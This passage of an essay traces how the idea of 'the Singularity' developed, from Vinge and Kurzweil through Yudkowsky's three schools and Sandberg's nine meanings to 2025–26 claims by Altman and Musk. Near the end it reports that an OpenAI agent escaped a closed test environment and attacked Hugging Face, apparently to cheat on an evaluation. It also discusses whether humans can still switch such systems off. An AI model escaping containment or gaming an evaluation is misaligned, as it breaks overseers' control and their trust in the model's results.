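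The first version compares new machines with people, while the last two describe changes in people themselves. They also differ in size. If ten billion people each became a million times more capable, their total capacity would be 10³² calculations per second, based on Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of the brain. That is a thousandth of what he had expected from a single year's new machines. The emphasis has moved from a calculation about hardware to the merger, but the date produced by that calculation has not changed.

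The merger is also the part of his forecast furthest behind schedule. His predictions for large computers were fairly accurate. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. But he also expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases during the 2010s, which it did not. In 2001 he predicted nanobots that could scan a living brain from its capillaries by about 2030, and as of 2026 nobody has built one.

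If machines match people in 2029 and the nanobots arrive decades later, superhuman machines will exist for years before anyone can merge with them. That future would be closer to the one Vinge described in 1993 than to Kurzweil's.

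## How the word spread and what it lost

Kurzweil's book made "the Singularity" widely known, but the word had already been spreading for twenty years, first among science-fiction readers and then in a small movement of technology enthusiasts.

### Science fiction and the first Singularitarians

Science-fiction readers were already joking about the Singularity in 1994. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a piece from that year in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* about an illness whose victims talk excitedly about the Singularity and think it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics. Two years later, the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod wrote in *The Stone Canal* of a day when people would control the Singularity, as they had learned to control fire.

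Vinge complained in 1983 that nobody could write realistic stories about what came after superhuman intelligence. SF Encyclopedia describes several ways writers got around this, such as telling the story through animals or through people whom the change passes by. Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003) puts the event well before the story starts, making it part of the setting.

The word "Singularitarian" came from the Extropians, whose mailing list carried the arguments of 1998. One of them, Mark Plus, defined it in 1991 as a person who believes the concept of a Singularity. It later came to mean an activist who tries to bring the Singularity about. Yudkowsky set out this meaning in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), describing the Singularity as a secular event that was possible, would benefit the world and was worth working towards. Kurzweil's 2005 book defines a Singularitarian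 more mildly, as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

The concept also changed when believers became activists. People can believe in an event that nobody can foresee, but to work towards it sensibly they need some idea of what will bring it about and what will follow. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) listed the technologies, efforts and resources needed to reach the Singularity, and proposed founding an institution for the purpose. Yudkowsky now treated the Singularity as a project to plan, whereas Vinge had compared it to an avalanche.

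### An institute, a university and a magazine cover

Yudkowsky helped found that institution, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000. Its website, which Sandberg quotes, defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed this up. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to how to build one that was.

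Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started a yearly Singularity Summit under the institute's auspices in 2006, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which opened the next year at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley and aimed to prepare future leaders for accelerating change. The university used the word in its name to refer to technologies that were already improving fast, whereas the institute used it to refer to a kind of mind that did not exist.

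In February 2011, *Time* magazine put the subject on its cover under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Lev Grossman, who wrote the cover story, called the Singularity "a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth". The headline paired Kurzweil's date with immortality, which had not been part of the definition for Ulam, Good or Vinge.

Counting uses of "singularity" is a poor way to date the word's rise, since mathematicians and physicists use it too. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured a related trend, the coverage of AI in the *New York Times*. They searched more than three million articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers then judged each paragraph. As a share of all articles, coverage fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose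 steeply from late 2009.

Kurzweil's book probably did not cause that rise, since it came out four years earlier. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about computer scientists who had met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the future of AI. When reporters began writing about AI more often, they already had Kurzweil's word for its most dramatic possible outcome.

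The workers also marked which hopes and fears each paragraph expressed, using a list by Fast and Horvitz. The list includes a good singularity, with immortality as the example, and a bad one, in which machines replace or kill people. Merging with machines is a separate item, although it is most of what Kurzweil means by the Singularity. Loss of control is also separate, and the share of AI articles expressing that fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Newspaper readers could therefore learn about Good's worry without seeing the word "singularity", or see the word used for paradise or catastrophe without any explanation of how either would come about.

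Such ideas had an audience before the movement existed. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mostly American sources from the 1960s onwards on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence. She finds three pictures of a posthuman future, the Promethean, the spontaneous and the scalar, and links them to different liberal ideas about what drives history. In one, free individuals remake themselves with technology. Another relies on markets to organise knowledge, and the third on adding up everyone's interests over the long term. In her account, transhumanists expected the transition to involve both continuity and radical change. People with very different views of the future could therefore adopt the same word, and Kurzweil's mixture of smooth curves and a "rupture" was less unusual than it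 looks.

### Three schools

By 2007, Yudkowsky was annoyed that people kept mashing different theses into what he called "Singularity paste". He separated them into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
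| Event Horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far; technology will soon improve on them, and the future will differ in kind | Nobody can know what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as intelligent | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that technology has made more intelligent can use their intelligence to make themselves more intelligent again | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

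Yudkowsky accepted only theses with premises and a conclusion. He rejected an old definition from the Extropians' FAQ, "the time when technological development will be at its fastest", because it picks out a date but nothing follows from it.

Yudkowsky called the schools logically distinct, and Moore's law supports this because it is a case where the claim of Accelerating Change holds and the others fail. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years for fifty years, it grows about 33-million-fold. The industry came close to that pace after 1971, and engineers planned for it years ahead. Humans did the work throughout, and no better mind took over and made the future unpredictable.

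The opposite case is a superintelligence that appears suddenly after slow progress. Sandberg modeled this, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, by holding human intelligence constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. Suppose people range from 95 to 105 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain one point a year. For 95 years, every machine is less capable than every person, and most people barely notice the difference between a machine at 20 and one at 40. Over the next ten years, machines overtake everybody. This would feel like an explosion to onlookers, although progress never accelerated. The core claim of Event Horizon could hold in this world while those of Accelerating Change and Intelligence Explosion fail.

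The ideas still overlap. An intelligence explosion produces superhuman minds, so anyone who expects one must also accept much of Event Horizon's core claim. They need not accept its strong claim, because people who knew a machine's goals might still predict the outcome.

The distinction matters most when judging evidence. Sandberg notes that historical growth data can show whether change is accelerating, but probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. A hundred years of falling computer prices, for example, is equally consistent with machines learning to redesign themselves or never doing so. Kurzweil's curves are evidence for the accelerating-change school, and people who cite them for the other two need a further argument.

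### Nine meanings and a formula

Sandberg surveyed the literature and found nine meanings of the word. He thought three main groups stood out, similar to Yudkowsky's three schools, but several of the nine meanings fit none of those schools.

| Meaning | Proponents Sandberg names | Closest school |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil, Smart | Accelerating Change |
| Self-improving technology | Flake | Accelerating Change |
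| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Intelligence Explosion |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | Event Horizon |
| Prediction horizon | Vinge | Event Horizon |
| Phase transition to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | None |
| Complexity disaster | Sornette, West | None |
| Inflexion point | The Extropian list of questions, Modis | None (Yudkowsky rejects it) |
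| Infinite progress | Few, if any | None |

The complexity disaster is the least familiar of these. This singularity results from the continued growth of cities and doesn't require thinking machines or new minds. Geoffrey West and his colleagues found that larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person. In their model, such a city grows faster than exponentially until it runs short of resources, then collapses unless an innovation lifts the limit. The larger city then reaches the next limit sooner, so people have to innovate ever more often and eventually can't keep up.

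If the Singularity means an inflexion point, it may already have passed. D. J. LePoire fitted an S-curve to the history of physics and placed its midpoint in 1925, which would mean that physics progressed fastest about a century ago.

Sandberg added that a singularity might be local or global and fast or slow, and that writers also disagree about whether the important thing is a single event or a long trend. "The Singularity will happen by 2045" can therefore mean that one laboratory's machine takes over in an afternoon or that the world economy reorganises over decades, and an argument for the slow economic change gives little support to the sudden takeover.

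Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, tried to bring the word's separate meanings back together. He and his colleagues organised conference sessions in 2009 and 2010 and then compiled a volume of essays, each followed by a critic's reply. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of the century has three ingredients: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Discontinuity here means a turning point in history, which he explained by analogy with the event horizon of a black hole. The formula describes Vinge's 1993 essay well, but it is too narrow as a general definition because it excludes Sandberg's straight-line case, which has no acceleration, and Ulam's sentence, which has no superintelligence.

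Eden also thought the debate had confused two opposite futures, one in which artificial minds overtake people and may destroy them, and another in which people become superintelligent through technology and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. He blamed films for much of the confusion. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had associated the word with hostile robots, whereas the researchers whose work he had collected worried about machines that were indifferent to people. The 2011 *New Yorker* sentence that credited Kurzweil with a Singularity of human-level machines also called it "the 'Matrix' moment".

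### The rapture for nerds

A character in MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Some Christians believe that in the Rapture, Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The science journalist John Horgan repeated the joke in 2008 and argued that the Singularity is a religious vision rather than a scientific one. In the introduction to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he cited Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes in the resurrection of Jesus, as clever people whose beliefs he found preposterous.

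In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, carefully compared the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people feel out of place in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and expect to live there in new bodies that do not decay. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a machine or a simulation.

The comparison fits some meanings of the word much better than others. Kurzweil offers a date, very long life and a universe that wakes up, and "Singularitarian" sounds like a name for a believer because Plus defined it that way. The comparison hardly applies to Solomonoff's equations for a research community that buys machines, or to West's work on cities.

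The defenders had several replies. Vinge reported in 2010 that journalists and friends kept asking him about the nerds' rapture. He answered that there are religious analogies in every direction, because technology now touches the deepest questions about the mind. He thought one of his own scenarios, with tiny networked sensors and processors throughout the environment, resembled animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things, more than any apocalypse. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which the Elon/Pew Predictions Database records, he had called his own claim "very narrow" beside the apocalyptic visions then in circulation. He was claiming only that people who made machines as intelligent as themselves would soon make more intelligent ones. But in the same answer he called this the end of the human era and everything after it "completely unknowable", so readers could understandably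 have taken it as a prophecy.

Kurzweil answered that his forecasts rest on data about computing. Yudkowsky complained of a fourth meaning, which he called Apocalyptism, in which nerds expect some unspecified huge thing to happen. He thought people invented it after reading a blog post about a newspaper article, without knowing any of the three theses. Eden objected that the religious label makes the debate look illegitimate, so nobody examines the arguments.

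The defenders are right that a resemblance does not refute a forecast. A flood forecast is no less likely to be true because it resembles the story of Noah, and people can test it by measuring the rain and the river. The resemblance is still a reason to look for wishful thinking. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, so his hope of living to see the Singularity gave him a motive to prefer assumptions that brought it within reach. Readers can check for this by examining each assumption. The mistakes in his calculation of 2045 would be there even if he had no interest in living forever. The suspicion also applies only to people who look forward to the event, and by 2001 Yudkowsky had stopped assuming that it would go well.

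### The retreat from the word

Some of the people who took superintelligence most seriously came to find the word a nuisance. Sandberg reported that some critics wanted to drop it. *FAI FAQ draft*, written for a list of questions about "friendly" AI, had to set aside the word's meanings in mathematics and physics and then explain three of its many possible technological meanings. Muehlhauser (2012), in an academic chapter, defined intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, hoping to avoid the common objection that discussions of the singularity rely on a human-centred idea of intelligence. By this definition, if one program needs a tenth of the computing power another needs to solve the same problems equally well, it is ten times as intelligent.

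The Singularity Institute, which studied the intelligence explosion, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. This was partly a business arrangement. Singularity University had acquired the Singularity Summit the month before, and the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with the university, which taught accelerating change and kept the word "singularity" in its name.

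In 1998, Bostrom asked which of three claims the word "singularity" stood for. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote about an intelligence explosion instead. He thought people had used "singularity" in too many different senses, and that it had acquired an almost millenarian air of technological utopia. His argument didn't need those meanings or associations.

Others thought the subject was finished. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling noted in a 2013 contribution to Edge that Kurzweil had just taken an ordinary engineering job at Google. He wrote that "a Singularity has no business model" and that a commercial company would never finance a cataclysm that ended the human era.

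### The executives' singularity

That was reasonable to write in 2013, but it seems less so now. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He wrote that digital superintelligence was close, and that so far things were much less weird than it seemed they should be. Fortune (2025) explained the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

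Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, had been making similar claims since at least 2017, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. In January 2026 Musk said on a podcast with Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University, that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). He called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", and expected an age of abundance. A few weeks later he described a new social network on which AI agents talk to one another as the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026). His earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. In 2024 he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, would arrive by 2025, and when it did not he moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

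Altman went further in July 2026, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses the remark alongside a security failure at OpenAI. An agent running on two of the company's models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, did not think this amounted to a singularity. He accepted that escaping from a test is part of what people fear, but the models were still pursuing a task people had given them. They had not set their own goals or learned to sustain themselves, and OpenAI could shut them down.

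Other executives are more careful. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, as saying that people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity itself is still ahead. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", which describes a curve without mentioning a break.

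Marcus complained that none of these executives had said what they meant, as far as he knew. That is a little unfair to Musk, whose "point of no return" is a definition of sorts, though not one that anybody could check. Marcus then tried several definitions himself:

- Technology grows beyond human control. Marcus replied that people could still switch the systems off. In his view, the Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI had launched the test without a physical firewall or its ordinary safeguards.
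- People merge with AI through brain implants and become much more intelligent. This has not happened.
- Nobody can see into the future any more. Marcus did not think people had reached that point either.
- A machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, as in Good's paper. Marcus had earlier chosen ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans should manage, as part of a bet, and by his count current systems could do no more than two.

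His list covers most of the word's history, and the claim that the singularity had arrived by the summer of 2026 fails on all four points. His count of tasks will become outdated first. His argument about switching the systems off is weaker than it looks, because people would also have to notice a problem in time and agree to act on it. He also pointed out that some companies were hiring again after expecting AI to replace staff. This counts against Musk's idea of abundance, but it has little bearing on whether machines can do research.

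Axios defines the singularity as "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution", a definition Marcus did not test. Altman has a case on that definition, because AI systems already speed up some of the work of building their successors. But the same article says the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement, because people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. A 2026 news report can therefore use "singularity" for a stage before full recursive self-improvement, whereas Vinge's 1993 usage included runaway self-improvement and the end of the human era.

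Researchers and investors tend to use the narrower terms. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, left it to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. A company called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and several colleagues are starting Discovery Loop with money from venture capitalists and computing power from Google. The company plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. The business model that Sterling said was missing now exists, but this shows only that investors think self-improving AI might be profitable. They could be wrong about how far the self-improvement will go.

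### What "gentle" leaves of a break

Altman's image of the event horizon makes some sense of the seemingly contradictory phrase "gentle singularity". An astronaut falling into a black hole might not notice crossing the horizon, but the singularity still lies ahead, and it is not gentle. For the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, the fall from the horizon to the singularity would take about a minute at most. If humanity passed a horizon smoothly in 2025, the image suggests that something violent will follow. Altman seems to have wanted the image only for the smooth crossing, and Musk uses "singularity" for the horizon itself.

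The image also no longer serves Vinge's purpose, which was to describe a future hidden from people who had not reached the horizon. Altman wrote as someone who had crossed the horizon and found life fairly normal. Elsewhere in the essay he described technological progress as a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Like Kurzweil's exponentials, such a curve has no point where it breaks.

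This keeps two of Eden's three ingredients, acceleration and superintelligence, and drops discontinuity. The physicist Eric Chaisson had already proposed that combination as an objection. He compares systems by how much energy flows through each gram of them every second, and by this measure complexity has risen from galaxies to living things to machines. Kilogram for kilogram, a resting person gives off energy several thousand times as fast as the Sun. Chaisson accepted that superintelligence might be the next step in this rise, but saw no reason to think it "any more important" than earlier ones. Eden called this a powerful argument against the singularity hypotheses. Ten years later, the head of a leading AI company was calling much the same picture the singularity.

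A gradual change has no moment of rupture, but it can still be a change in kind. Latin turned into French over many centuries, and parents and children always understood each other, yet a Roman soldier could not have followed a conversation in medieval Paris. Superhuman minds might arrive in the same way, with each year understandable to people who had lived through the year before, but the end result incomprehensible to someone from 2020. Vinge's 1998 objection to the horizon image still applies, because a change in the minds that drive progress might be too large for unaltered people to absorb, however slowly it came.

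A slow singularity can still be dangerous. A company that hands one more decision to its machines every month could lose control of them without anyone knowing when it happened. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi accused Altman of trying to convince people that everything would be fine when, in his view, the default was that it would not be.

The gentle version is also much harder to test. A machine meets Good's definition only if it surpasses every person at every intellectual task, and Kurzweil is wrong if 2045 passes without a singularity. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, if the transformation starts while people are in control and daily life seems normal, anyone can take each new AI ability as another sign that it has arrived. Altman could say in 2026 that the singularity was here, and nothing observed that year would have forced him to retract the claim. Recursive self-improvement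 is easier to check, because an outsider can ask how much people still contribute to building the next model.
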